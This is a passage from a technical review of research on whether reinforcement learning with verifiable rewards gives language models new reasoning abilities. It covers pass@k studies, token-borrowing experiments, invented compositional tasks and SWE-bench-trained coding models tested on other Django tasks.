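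The base model again caught up with the RL-trained model when only final answers were graded. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the RL-trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The AIME 2025 result is stronger evidence because those problems came out after the base model's training data was collected. The lead was much less apparent on MATH500 and AMC 2023, where the base model also soon found correct solutions, and there was no improvement on Minerva.

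The checker is the weak point. To count as correct, a chain of thought has to be complete as well as accurate, and base models often skip steps. When Yue's group checked AIME solutions by hand, they set aside one base-model solution as ambiguous for that reason. If the checker rejects terse but valid solutions, some of the RL model's measured lead comes from having learned to write out its working. Wen and colleagues guarded against errors by comparing three rules, which required one, most or all of the checks to approve a solution, and they inspected some verdicts by hand. But repeated checks by the same model won't remove a consistent bias toward fuller explanations.

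They also offer a theorem explaining why a reward for right answers should improve reasoning. Let α be the chance that correct reasoning leads to a right answer, β the chance that flawed reasoning does, and p_c the share of attempts with correct reasoning. In a large group of attempts, the average GRPO advantage of a correctly reasoned attempt is

(1 − p_c)(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive whenever α is greater than β. With α = 0.9, β = 0.1 and p_c = 0.2, correctly reasoned attempts have an average advantage of about +1.46 and flawed ones about −0.36, so training favours sound reasoning without ever examining it.

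But the theorem describes RL reinforcing correct reasoning that the model already produces some of the time, which is elicitation. When Wen and colleagues reproduced the training, scores on the stricter measure rose noticeably within the first 20 steps, which also suggests elicitation. Their results do weaken the claim that the base model already had the same solutions. If it had reasoned correctly even once in a few hundred attempts on those AIME problems, it should have caught up with the trained model by 1,024 attempts.

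### Training for longer

RL may add new abilities only after far more training than most studies give it. Liu, Diao and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, argued this in 2025, using a training recipe called ProRL. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on a mixture of mathematics and other reasoning tasks for much longer than usual. To keep the model exploring, they penalised drift from a reference copy and periodically replaced that copy. They reported that ProRL expanded what the model could solve, including on some tasks where the starting model had failed every attempt.

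Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, tested the released ProRL models with more attempts per problem. Four of the co-authors were also ProRL researchers. Each model made 4,096 or 8,192 attempts per problem on most of the mathematics and up to 16,384 on some invented puzzles. Version 2 of the ProRL model solved 48 problems that the starting model missed, only nine of them in mathematics, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved. Both models solved 2,388, and neither solved 793.

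On some tasks, allowing more attempts caused large changes in the gap between the two models. On one graph-colouring puzzle, version 1 of ProRL succeeded in 96% of single attempts and the starting model in 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL led by 28% to 4% with one attempt but trailed by 30% to 40% with 1,024. ProRL stayed ahead on three other puzzles, including a harder version of graph colouring, even at the largest number of attempts the researchers tried, which is the best evidence that the longer training gave the model new abilities.

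Counts of gains and losses are unreliable for problems that a model rarely solves. Suppose two identical models each solve a problem once in 8,192 attempts on average. If both make 8,192 attempts, there is a 47% chance that exactly one of them succeeds, and the problem then counts as a gain or a loss even though the models are the same. Some of the 48 gains and 175 losses must come from chance. But chance should produce roughly equal numbers of gains and losses, so it can't explain why losses were so much more common. Comparing two batches of attempts by the same model would show how many gains and losses to expect from chance alone.

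A model that fails a problem on every attempt may still be able to solve it. After 8,192 failures, one can say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 1 in 2,700. In an earlier case, the developers of AceReason-Nemotron, another RL-trained model, credited it with solving four AIME 2024 problems that its starting model failed to solve in 64 attempts. According to the project page, the starting model solved three of them within 1,024 attempts and the fourth after 5,120. Since 5,120 uniform random guesses would nearly always include the correct answer to an AIME problem, the page also gives examples of the reasoning.

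Wu and colleagues trained the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on the same dataset with RL and with SFT, which makes the comparison fairer than the distillation result above. With 256 attempts per problem, coverage after SFT was at least as high as the base model's on all six mathematics benchmarks. After RL, it was lower than the base model's on four of the six. On Minerva, RL was ahead on a single attempt, 40.8% to 36.0%, but with 256 attempts SFT reached 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and the RL-trained model 55.2%.

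### Solutions that appear once in a thousand attempts

Whether one success in many attempts shows an ability, as the argument assumes, depends on what the ability is for. A programmer with a good set of tests can run 1,000 attempts and keep the one that passes. Someone asking for medical advice has no such test, so a model that is right once in 1,000 attempts will almost always give them a wrong answer. Majority voting wouldn't help, because the right answer would hardly ever be the most common one.

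Yue and colleagues accept that pass@k doesn't measure practical usefulness and say they use it to find the limits of what a model can do. On their project page, they justify using large k by how RL works. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a right answer, that answer may come up during millions of training attempts and be reinforced. If the chance is 1 in 10 billion, the answer will almost certainly never come up. On this view, a base model's pass@k at large k estimates how many problems have right answers that RL could reinforce. That is a sensible use of the measure, but the result then concerns where the trained ability came from, which may matter little to a developer choosing a model.

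Improved reliability can also look like a new ability. Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must go right. A model that gets each step right 10% of the time will complete the task on average once in 10 billion attempts. If training raises that to 90%, it will complete the task 35% of the time. Measured by pass@k at any practical k, the task looks impossible before training and fairly easy afterward, even though training only made existing steps more reliable. The boundary between eliciting an ability and creating one therefore depends on whether the researcher tests the steps or the whole task.

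### Borrowing words from the trained model

Another way to measure what RL adds is to change how the base model generates text and see how much of RL's gain it can match without the training. Zhang and colleagues did this in October 2026 with Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they trained with GRPO. They tested both on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, after removing duplicates of the 2022 and 2023 problems from the training data. RL raised accuracy from 10.00% to 19.32%.

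They started with power sampling, which Karan and Du proposed in 2025 to get better reasoning from a base model without training. It raises the probability of each whole response to a power, here 4, and rescales the results. A response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Lowering the temperature instead sharpens each choice of token separately, without accounting for the tokens that could follow. Sampling exactly from the new distribution is impractical, so the method repeatedly rewrites parts of a response and accepts or rejects each rewrite according to its probability.

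If RL only made likely responses more likely, power sampling should recover most of RL's gain. On MATH500, it recovered 18% to 27% of that gain, depending on the model. On AIME, it gave no consistent improvement, and for the 4-billion-parameter model the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. These results are evidence against the simplest version of the elicitation account. But power sampling only approximates the sharpened distribution, and the approximation may be poor for long solutions, many of which ended in repetition.

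Next, Zhang and colleagues ran the base and RL-trained models side by side. At each step, both models rank the possible next tokens. If they agree on the most likely one, the base model picks the next token in its usual, partly random way. If they disagree, the RL-trained model's top choice goes into the text, and the base model continues from there. They also tried several changes that gave the base model less help:

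| How the model writes its response | Accuracy on AIME, % | Share of RL gain recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model alone | 10.00 | – |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.23 | 35% |
| The same, taking its own top choice wherever the two models disagree | 14.74 | 51% |
| Base model, taking the RL-trained model's top choice wherever they disagree | 18.44 | 90.5% |
| RL-trained model alone | 19.32 | 100% |

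The models disagreed at about 4% of positions, and borrowing the RL-trained model's token at those positions recovered 90.5% of the gain (95% interval 77% to 109%). The RL-trained model typically opens with "Alright, I have this problem", and the first borrowed word was "Alright" in every response.

The effect of that one word is less certain than the 35% suggests. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright, I" raised accuracy to only 11.61%, and repeated evaluations of the unaltered base model varied between about 8.2% and 10.3%. Still, the word may well account for a noticeable part of the gain. That part looks like elicitation, since the word contains no mathematics and presumably leads the model to continue in the style of someone working carefully through a problem.

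The later borrowed tokens are harder to dismiss. Borrowed tokens made up only 4% of the text, but the responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so the base model borrowed about 250 per response. Even if each one were a choice between just two options, there would be 2²⁵⁰ possible combinations, more than enough to steer a solution anywhere. Every borrowed token also influences what the base model writes next, and its responses became nearly twice as long as when it worked alone. Similarly, a weak chess player would win more often if a grandmaster chose two moves in each game, but that wouldn't show that the grandmaster knows little that the weak player doesn't.

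Fixed rules for inserting words typical of the RL-trained model didn't work. The RL-trained model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, often before checking a result. When the researchers forced the base model to write "Wait" in similar places, accuracy fell to 4.48%. In successful responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, about three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and only about 2% were opening or pause words. The RL-trained model seems to help by selecting the word needed at a particular point, which may well be the hard part of solving a problem.

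In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba had earlier run similar experiments with Qwen2.5-32B, swapping tokens between the base model and RL-trained versions wherever their probabilities differed by more than a set amount. On AIME 2024, about 38 tokens per response from one RL-trained version raised the base model's score from 8% to that version's 25%. Matching a stronger version, which scored about 44%, took 280 tokens. Putting base-model tokens into the RL-trained models' responses removed the gains, which took 29 tokens for the weaker version and 173 for the stronger. Where the probabilities differed, the RL-trained model's top choice was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time. RL therefore mostly promoted tokens that the base model already ranked highly, but a long series of such tokens can still form a solution that the base model would almost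 never write.

With more attempts per problem, Zhang's base model caught up with its RL-trained version, much as in Yue's experiments. These figures, in percent, come from a separate and larger run on the same 120 problems:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | RL-trained model | Base model with borrowed tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.26 | 19.77 | 18.98 |
| 16 | 31.02 | 39.41 | 41.69 |
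| 64 | 43.29 | 51.85 | 54.73 |
| 128 | 52.50 | 57.10 | 60.96 |
| 256 | 61.64 | 61.40 | 67.50 |

At 256 attempts, the base and RL-trained models were level, and the base model with borrowed tokens was about 6 points ahead of both. Its lead was statistically significant over the RL-trained model but narrowly missed significance over the base model. Using the RL-trained model for 92% of attempts and the base model for the rest gave only 61.45%, so the benefit came from combining the two within a response. The researchers checked only final answers, and 256 uniform random guesses would include the correct answer for 23% of AIME problems, so guessing may have inflated all three models' scores.

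This result shows a gap in the argument from crossing curves. With help from the RL-trained model's choices, the base model solved more problems than the RL-trained model solved alone, so the RL-trained model's pass@256 understates what it learned. This suggests that RL can teach a model something useful and narrow its output in the same training run, and that pass@k at large k measures only the combined effect. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the result doesn't prove that RL created solutions the base model could never find.

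### How rare solutions get lost

A model with less varied output covers fewer problems, but less random wording doesn't fully explain the loss. When Yue and colleagues raised the temperature of an RL-trained model until its output was as unpredictable as the base model's, its coverage improved slightly but remained below the base model's. Wu and colleagues found that the ProRL model's word choice had become more random on average after RL, while its final answers had become less varied.

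*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) attributes the shrinkage to how seldom RL samples rare solutions. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a GRPO group of eight attempts contains no success 92% of the time, and the reward then provides no learning signal for that problem. Even if the problem comes up ten times in training, there is a 45% chance that all 80 attempts fail. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems change the same weights and can make the solution even rarer, until it has practically vanished before RL could reinforce it.

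If this account is right, losses should be concentrated among problems the base model solves about 0.2% to 10% of the time. Zhou reports that they were, and proposes a remedy. The base model attempts each problem eight times before training on it begins. If all eight attempts fail, training ignores the reward for that problem and only penalises the model for moving away from the base model. On the held-out Omni-MATH problems, this reportedly raised pass@256 to 73.0%, compared with 68.3% for ordinary GRPO and 69.1% for the base model.

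Those numbers need an independent check. The average GRPO scores on Omni-MATH match Yue's results after 150 steps to the decimal, at both 1 and 256 attempts, although Zhou trained for 1,000 steps. The paper also counts 654 lost problems within the vulnerable range but only 201 in total, and these can't both describe the same set. The mechanism rests on simple arithmetic and is plausible for training problems. It explains less about held-out problems, because the model is never rewarded for solving them during training, so its coverage of them can change only through what it learns from other problems.

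Wu and colleagues tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter model over 300 steps of RL and found that it gradually lost the ability to solve some problems. On OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, its pass@256 fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. Relative to the starting model, it had gained 13 problems and lost 22 by step 30, and had gained 5 and lost 61 by step 300. On AIME 2025, coverage rose slightly before falling below its initial level, so measuring only at the end would have missed the temporary gain.

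If changes to the training method can prevent the loss of coverage, RL doesn't inevitably cause it. In *Flat-RLVR*, Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026) propose a method that at regular intervals shifts the model's weights slightly in the direction that hurts performance most, calculates the update from there, and applies it to the original weights. This favours solutions that still work after small changes to the weights, which they argue makes training less likely to concentrate on a few common answers. They report higher pass@256 in mathematics with single-attempt accuracy preserved. However, preserving coverage shows only that RL destroyed less of what the base model could do. Tasks the model never solved before training make it easier to test whether RL can add an ability.

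## Invented tasks that the model could not do before training

When researchers invent a task with rules that appear nowhere on the internet, they know that the model hasn't practised it. They can choose which parts of the task to teach in advance, confirm that the model fails at the rest, and see whether further training changes that. This removes contamination as an explanation for any improvement, and makes it easier than on a mathematics benchmark to check whether training only elicited an ability the model already had. The model may still fail at first only because the notation is unfamiliar, so these experiments need to control for that.

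### From single functions to chains

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, built such a task from 25 short Python functions that transform strings. They gave the functions names like func_16, which carry no hint of what they do, and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two stages:

1. The model saw the code of one function and worked out its output for a given string. The researchers kept the correct solutions, deleted the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these examples, so it had to learn what each name stood for.
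2. The model then practised by RL on problems that gave only the names, with a reward for the right final string. One copy practised single functions and another practised pairs, such as func_2(func_16(x)).

The first stage covered all 25 functions. For the second stage, the researchers split the functions into two sets, used one set for RL and built the test problems from the other.

One test problem is func_10(func_14(func_2("htoek"))). The innermost function, func_2, removes vowels and leaves "htk". Then func_14 doubles every letter, giving "hhttkk", and func_10 alternates lower and upper case, so the answer is "hHtTkK". The model trained by RL on pairs of functions got this right, although it had not been trained on chains of three. The model trained by RL on single functions skipped the doubling and answered "hTk".

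The table shows approximate percent accuracy on the test problems. The last row is for a copy trained on pairs by rejection fine-tuning, a form of SFT in which a model imitates its own correct attempts.

| Second stage | One function | Two | Three | Four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RL on single functions | 90 | under 25 | near 0 | near 0 |
| RL on pairs | – | 64 | 27 | 15 |
| Imitation on pairs | – | 15 | at most 2.6 | – |

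The low scores in the first row reflect a failure to combine functions, because errors in applying each one can't account for them. A model that applies each function correctly 90% of the time should solve about 81% of pairs and 73% of triples if its errors are independent, and the model trained on single functions scored far below that. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified the responses to triples and labelled more than half of this model's as ignoring the composition. After RL on pairs, that error disappeared, and most of the remaining failures were mistakes in applying a single function.

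More attempts did not help the first-stage model catch up on long chains. With five functions, a model trained by RL on single functions and pairs led it by 4 points on one attempt and by about 25 points at 1,024 attempts. On single functions and pairs, the gap shrank with more attempts, as it did on the mathematics benchmarks that Yue and colleagues used. Yuan and colleagues suggest that RL provided little incentive to learn anything new on those benchmarks because the base models could already solve most of the problems.

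A less favourable reading is that the first stage created the weakness. Llama had presumably seen many nested function calls in ordinary code. It then trained on 116,000 solutions that each applied one function, which may have taught it to stop after one. In that case, RL on pairs partly restored an ability that the fine-tuning had suppressed. Repeated sampling wouldn't reveal the suppressed ability if the habit of stopping affected nearly every attempt. A simple control would be to tell the first-stage model to apply the functions one at a time, starting with the innermost.

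Functions that leave many inputs unchanged also complicate the comparison with imitation. Reversing the order of the words, for example, does nothing to a one-word string. A model that ignores such a function still gets the right answer on those inputs, and rejection fine-tuning then trains it to imitate that solution. RL rewards the same shortcut but also penalises it when it fails. In addition, three pairs of functions compute the same thing under different names, so the RL data may have included an equivalent of a "held-out" function. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reuses the task with 21 functions, after removing duplicates and functions that leave most inputs unchanged.

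The model was also imitating itself, so the comparison doesn't show whether SFT can teach composition from good demonstrations. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with solutions written by a program. The tasks were operations on data structures, such as inserting and deleting items in a list. SFT worked well on problems of the trained sizes but much worse on larger ones, where RL did better.

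### Transfer to a number puzzle

Yuan and colleagues also tested whether learning to combine string functions helps with Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 95, 14 and 18 can reach 99 with 95 + 18 − 14. No model in this experiment was trained with RL on Countdown, but some had learned its basic skills through rejection fine-tuning in the first stage.

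| First stage | RL on strings | Countdown with three numbers, % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strings and Countdown | none | 17 |
| Strings and Countdown | single functions | 20 |
| Strings and Countdown | single functions and pairs | 35 |
| Strings only | single functions and pairs | complete failure |

With four numbers, the model that had practised pairs of string functions solved about 6% of the problems, while the others solved almost none. This is far transfer in content. RL on strings was not enough without the pairs (second row). The researchers conclude that the combining skill transfers only if the model already has the basic skills of the new task.

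That condition may partly reflect task familiarity. Llama could surely add and subtract before any Countdown practice, so its complete failure without that practice suggests that it lacked something else, perhaps the required answer format. The 15-point gain from practising pairs could also have arisen without any general skill of composition, if RL on pairs mainly taught the model to keep working for longer. Longer work could help on Countdown because it lets a model try more combinations, and the successful response to the "htoek" problem repeats and rechecks its steps at length. Comparing models at equal response lengths would test this explanation.

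The claim about transfer has also narrowed. The preprint's abstract says the model had never trained on composed Countdown problems, while the abstract of the 2026 conference version says only that it had never trained on them with RL. The difference matters because even the simplest Countdown problem combines two numbers.

### What RL needs to start from

In other experiments, too, practising parts separately was not enough. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that RL on isolated mathematical skills greatly improved each one, but models mostly failed when a problem required two of them together. He and colleagues found the same in three model families. RL on single operations barely improved performance on sequences of mixed operations, while RL on the sequences improved performance on both. The gap was largest for segment trees, which require a model to work out several branches and merge the results.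 Every model could do the single steps almost perfectly, but the accuracy of the one trained only on those steps fell to nearly zero as the trees grew.

Researchers disagree about whether RL can teach composition to a model that has seen no examples of it. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, used arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10, with the answers wrapping round at 11 and the numbers disguised by a fresh set of symbols in each problem. Some problems ask for the result of a series of steps ("evaluation"), and others give the result and ask for the starting number ("inversion"). The researchers first fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on problems of two to five steps, using solutions that worked forwards, backwards or a mixture of both. RL then used problems of six to nine steps. These are the accuracies on the longer problems, in percent:

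| Solutions in SFT | Inversion, before RL | Inversion, after RL | Evaluation, before RL | Evaluation, after RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forwards | 10.7 | 11.0 | 97.1 | 99.3 |
| Backwards | 38.9 | 96.0 | 11.9 | 11.6 |
| Both | 27.1 | 94.1 | 64.3 | 97.1 |

Through RL, models learned to apply a method to longer problems and to choose the right method for each problem, but they never learned a method that was missing from the SFT data. The models whose scores stayed near 11% did little better than the 9% expected from guessing among eleven symbols, so they produced few sound solutions for RL to reinforce.

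The same study then chained problems together, using the answer to each in the next. RL on chains of three to five problems helped only if SFT had included chains of two. Krishnamurthy and colleagues say that this is "in tension" with Yuan's result. The results may differ because Yuan's model began RL on pairs, the shortest possible chains, whereas the Qwen model went straight from single problems to chains of at least three and may have succeeded too rarely to learn. Training the Qwen model with RL on chains of two would test this explanation.

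Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, experimented with leaving a function out of RL on the string task. Only composed problems that used the function could repair the resulting weakness, and more practice on the function alone could not. If RL teaches a general skill of composition, that skill may therefore not apply equally well to every function the model knows.

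### Models whose pretraining is fully known

Llama and Qwen were trained on vast amounts of text before any of these experiments, so it is uncertain what they could already do. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, removed that uncertainty by training models with 100 million parameters from scratch. They pretrained the models on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated word problems about quantities such as the numbers of animals in different zoos. They measured a problem's difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations it needs, and marked an attempt correct only if both its steps and its answer were right, to exclude lucky guesses.

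In the main experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. RL then used problems from one of four ranges: 7 to 10, 9 to 12, 11 to 14, or 17 to 20 operations. On problems within the pretraining range, RL raised accuracy on a single attempt but never raised pass@128. On longer problems, RL with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42 points. It helped even on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model hardly ever solved. RL on problems that were too easy or too hard did not produce these gains.

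Zhang and colleagues call the productive range the model's "edge of competence", where it usually fails but sometimes succeeds. They use this idea to reconcile Yue's results with Yuan's, on the grounds that pretraining already covers ordinary mathematics and programming well.

A second experiment varied how much of the pretraining data came from a particular setting. Pretraining covered problems of every length in one setting, such as zoos, but only two-operation problems in another, such as schools. RL then used equal numbers of problems from both. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL did not make the model competent in it. When it made up 1%, the model learned during RL to solve school problems with up to 20 operations.

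The 1% figure is specific to this experiment and isn't a general threshold. It amounts to about 100 million tokens in this corpus, for a model that had little else to learn. The RL data also included the second setting, so the experiment shows how much exposure the model needed before RL could work in that setting, but it doesn't show that skill in zoo problems carried over without practice.

Continuing ordinary pretraining on problems with 11 to 14 operations before RL gave better results on the hardest problems than using the same total amount of compute for RL alone.

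Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) provide further evidence from a model that learns rules for rewriting strings of symbols and whose pretraining is fully known. After RL, the model solved held-out problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Rejection fine-tuning helped early on, but its gains then levelled off, much as in Yuan's experiment.

### Learning from no successes

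Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, looked for a way to start RL on problems where the model fails every attempt. They turned Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry, into a small programming language and wrote new families of puzzles for it. In one family, called HAS, the program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

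The starting model, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the 100 HAS test puzzles in 128 attempts each. With 12,800 failures, its average success rate was very probably below 1 in 4,000. Ordinary RL on 742 other HAS puzzles did not improve it. Training therefore began with a graded reward, the share of test cases that a program passes. Suppose four programs pass 2, 4, 4 and 6 of ten cases. A right-or-wrong reward gives all four zero, but under the graded reward the best program has an advantage of +1.41 and the worst −1.41, so training can favour the better one.

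The graded reward stopped helping after about 100 steps, when almost no program passed every case. Sun and colleagues then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. They compare this to "grokking", in which a network suddenly generalizes after long training.

Even a 0.5% success rate is enough to restart learning. With 48 puzzles per step and 16 attempts at each, about four puzzles per step would have at least one successful attempt.

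This is the strongest evidence here that RL can make a model solve problems it practically never solved before. The new ability is narrow, however, because the test puzzles differ from the training puzzles only in details such as the colour sequence. It is also unclear from the sudden jump how much the model had to learn. A single persistent mistake about the unfamiliar language could have made every program fail, and correcting it would produce a similar jump. Comparing programs from just before and just after the jump would help distinguish a corrected mistake from a new strategy.

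The method doesn't always work. On PREPEND, a harder family, the graded reward rose a little and then levelled off, and the model never produced a complete solution. An alternative was to train on easier puzzle families before HAS, but the results depended on the family. Training on matching colour patterns led to near-mastery of HAS, while training on reading the tape as a binary number did not, even though the two families were about equally hard.

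### A curriculum with a teacher's help

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied related ideas to ordinary mathematics problems. Each round of their curriculum has three steps:

1. The model attempts every training problem up to 256 times, and the researchers sort the problems by how many attempts the first success takes.
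2. They choose 10 problems that the model solves only after more than 32 attempts and 10 that it doesn't solve within 256. A teacher model writes solutions to these 20, and the trained model imitates them through SFT.
3. RL then continues on a range of problems chosen to include enough that the model can sometimes solve.

After three rounds of the curriculum, average pass@256 across five models and three benchmarks was 9.8 points higher than before training. Plain RL lowered the average by 0.5 points, with effects ranging from a 14-point gain for Qwen3-8B to a 15-point loss for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Counting each model separately, the starting models left 538 problems unsolved, and the models trained with the curriculum solved 226 of these. The trained models still left 350 problems unsolved, so they must have failed on 38 that the starting models had solved.

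Those counts may be unreliable. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the paper lists 86 unsolved problems before training, but the benchmark scores it reports imply only 53. Some starting scores are also suspiciously low, such as the 15.2% on MATH500 in one attempt by DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which had already been trained on a stronger model's reasoning. Part of the improvement may therefore come from learning to finish an answer or format it properly.

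The main comparison includes only the starting model, plain RL and the full curriculum, so it doesn't separate the teacher's contribution from RL's. Even sixty worked solutions could matter, since training on a single problem can change a model's scores considerably. A run with the teacher's solutions but no RL would show how much the solutions contribute on their own. The graded reward in the Manufactoria experiment is better evidence of what RL can do alone, because the model had no solutions to copy.

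### Whether a new combination is a new ability

Yuan and colleagues count a reasoning strategy as a new skill if it lets a model solve previously unsolvable problems by systematically combining abilities it already has. A model can learn something new this way even if it had every part beforehand, just as a programmer who knows the language can learn by writing a new kind of program. It is more useful to ask how far the skill of combining transfers to other problems. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, warn that researchers often confuse new combinations with longer problems. Zhang's extension from 10 operations to 20 is largely a gain in length, while Yuan's held-out functions and Countdown test are closer to new combinations.

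Sun and colleagues compared several kinds of novelty by training the 4-billion-parameter model to write simulations of bouncing balls. After RL on six basic kinds of scene, it solved 60–70% of problems that combined two kinds, such as a moving container with gravity, up from almost none. It solved 50–75% of slightly harder scenes but fewer than 10% of the hardest. It still solved almost none of the scenes that required a different approach, such as finding a starting state that makes the motion repeat exactly. *OMEGA* found a similar failure on mathematics problems that needed a new strategy.

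The main models in these experiments have between 100 million and 8 billion parameters, so these failures may not extend to much larger ones. The tasks also have clearly separated parts and an exact check of the answer, which ordinary work rarely has, and Yuan and colleagues name this as a limitation. In a pilot study that moved beyond invented tasks to benchmarks in which models call software tools, He and colleagues found preliminary evidence that practising single calls is again a poor substitute for practising whole sequences.

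## Coding models trained on SWE-bench and tested on other tasks

Programming is one of the few kinds of ordinary work that a computer can check, because developers write tests for their code. SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, uses such tests to grade models. In each task, the model gets an issue (a written report of a bug or a missing feature) from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the project's code from before the developers fixed it, and has to write its own fix. The fix must pass tests that the old code failed, without breaking tests that the old code passed. The model sees neither set of tests. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of these tasks that software engineers have reviewed. Django, a framework for building websites, supplies 46% of them.

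Models usually work on SWE-bench as agents, running commands, opening files and editing code over many steps. A program called a harness gives the model these tools and returns the results. Several groups have trained open models to fix issues this way and reported much higher SWE-bench scores. Shibaev and colleagues reasoned that if this training improves programming in general, the models should also do better on other tasks in Django, which supplies nearly half of SWE-bench Verified.

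### Three other tasks in Django

The researchers built three tasks from one version of Django's code. Each concerns a single method, which is a function that belongs to a class:

- **Writing.** The model sees a source file with one method's body removed, along with a description of what the method should do, and writes the method.
- **Completing.** The model sees the file up to about halfway through a method, without a description, and writes the rest.
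- **Repairing.** The model sees a file with one broken method and the error messages from Django's tests. It has to find the broken method and correct it. Most of the broken versions are failed attempts by other language models.

An answer counts as correct if it passes Django's own tests. The researchers trained on 3,180 methods and held out 359 for testing. Classes can inherit code from one another, so they kept each class on the same side of the split as all its ancestors and descendants. Otherwise the training data might have included methods closely related to the test methods. To test on a less similar task, they used 341 self-contained algorithm problems from LiveCodeBench.

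They then tested seven public models that other groups had trained for SWE-bench. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of them and their starting models. The SWE-bench scores come from the developers' own reports.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | LiveCodeBench | Writing | Completing | Repairing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (starting model) | 7.0 | 28.2 | 64.1 | 60.2 | 47.4 |
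| Skywork-SWE | 38.0 | 27.3 | 68.8 | 57.7 | 41.8 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 40.2 | 25.2 | 66.6 | 55.2 | 40.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (starting model) | 1.8 | 15.2 | 52.9 | 51.0 | 17.8 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 15.2 | 6.7 | 5.9 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-32B (starting model) | 23.0 | 61.0 | 67.4 | 43.5 | 46.8 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | 42.2 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 44.3 | 51.3 |

All seven models gained between 13 and 33 points on SWE-bench Verified. On the other four tests, they improved in only 10 of the 28 comparisons. Only DeepSWE-Preview improved on more tests than it got worse on.

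The researchers also trained the two Qwen2.5-Coder models themselves, by SFT on one Django task at a time. These are the results for the larger model:

| Trained on | Writing | Completing | Repairing | LiveCodeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nothing further | 64.1 | 60.2 | 47.4 | 28.2 |
| Writing | 71.0 | 54.6 | 42.9 | 22.9 |
| Completing | 66.0 | 74.7 | 24.5 | 25.2 |
| Repairing | 69.1 | 56.8 | 56.3 | 25.5 |

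Across both models, accuracy rose in all six tests on the trained task but in only 5 of 18 on untrained tasks. Training on repairing methods also improved both models' accuracy at writing them, by 5.0 and 2.8 points, compared with 7.0 and 5.3 from training on writing. A repair ends with writing out a whole correct method, so the two tasks overlap considerably. Training on writing did not improve repairs, perhaps because writing doesn't involve searching for errors.

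### What the comparison can show

Counting improvements and declines gives a half-point change the same weight as a 40-point one. Each model attempted each question once, always choosing the most probable next token, and a score on 359 methods has a standard error of about 2.5 points. On LiveCodeBench, the scores of six of the seven public models changed by less than 3 points, so those results are best read as showing no measurable change.

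Two models, SWE-agent-LM-7B and OpenHands LM 32B, account for nearly nine tenths of the overall drop in score on the Django tasks. The other five dropped by an average of about 1.6 points. Shibaev and colleagues found that these two models sometimes did not follow the instructions on how to answer. SWE-agent-LM-7B, for instance, wrapped its methods in the tags it had used as an agent. These tags made 113 answers unusable on tasks the starting model had got right, and another 54 answers had faulty indentation.

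The researchers reply that 52.8% of the regressions (questions that a model got right before training and wrong after) came from real mistakes and not from format. But a breakdown of the losses alone can't show how much ability a model lost overall, because any two models will disagree on some questions. SWE-agent-LM-32B wrote 239 methods correctly, compared with 230 for its starting model. They had 213 of these in common, so SWE-agent-LM-32B lost 17 and gained 26.

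Six of the seven models did slightly better at writing methods, by 0.3 to 4.7 points. If training had no effect and each score was equally likely to rise or fall, at least six of seven would rise about 6% of the time. The evidence for a real effect is weaker than this figure suggests, because four of the six share a starting model, and one unluckily low score for that model would make all four gains look larger. If the effect is real, it is small compared with the gains on SWE-bench. This training also had little to help with in this task, because the median test method is four lines long and the model is already given the right file.

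### Giving the agents back their tools

In the main comparison, models trained as agents were tested without a harness. Shibaev and colleagues also ran the writing task with a harness. The model got the file's location but not its contents, and had ten steps to read the file, add the method and submit.

| Model | File in the prompt, no tools | Agent with ten steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 52.9 | 0.0 |
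| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 5.9 | 24.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 64.1 | 8.6 |
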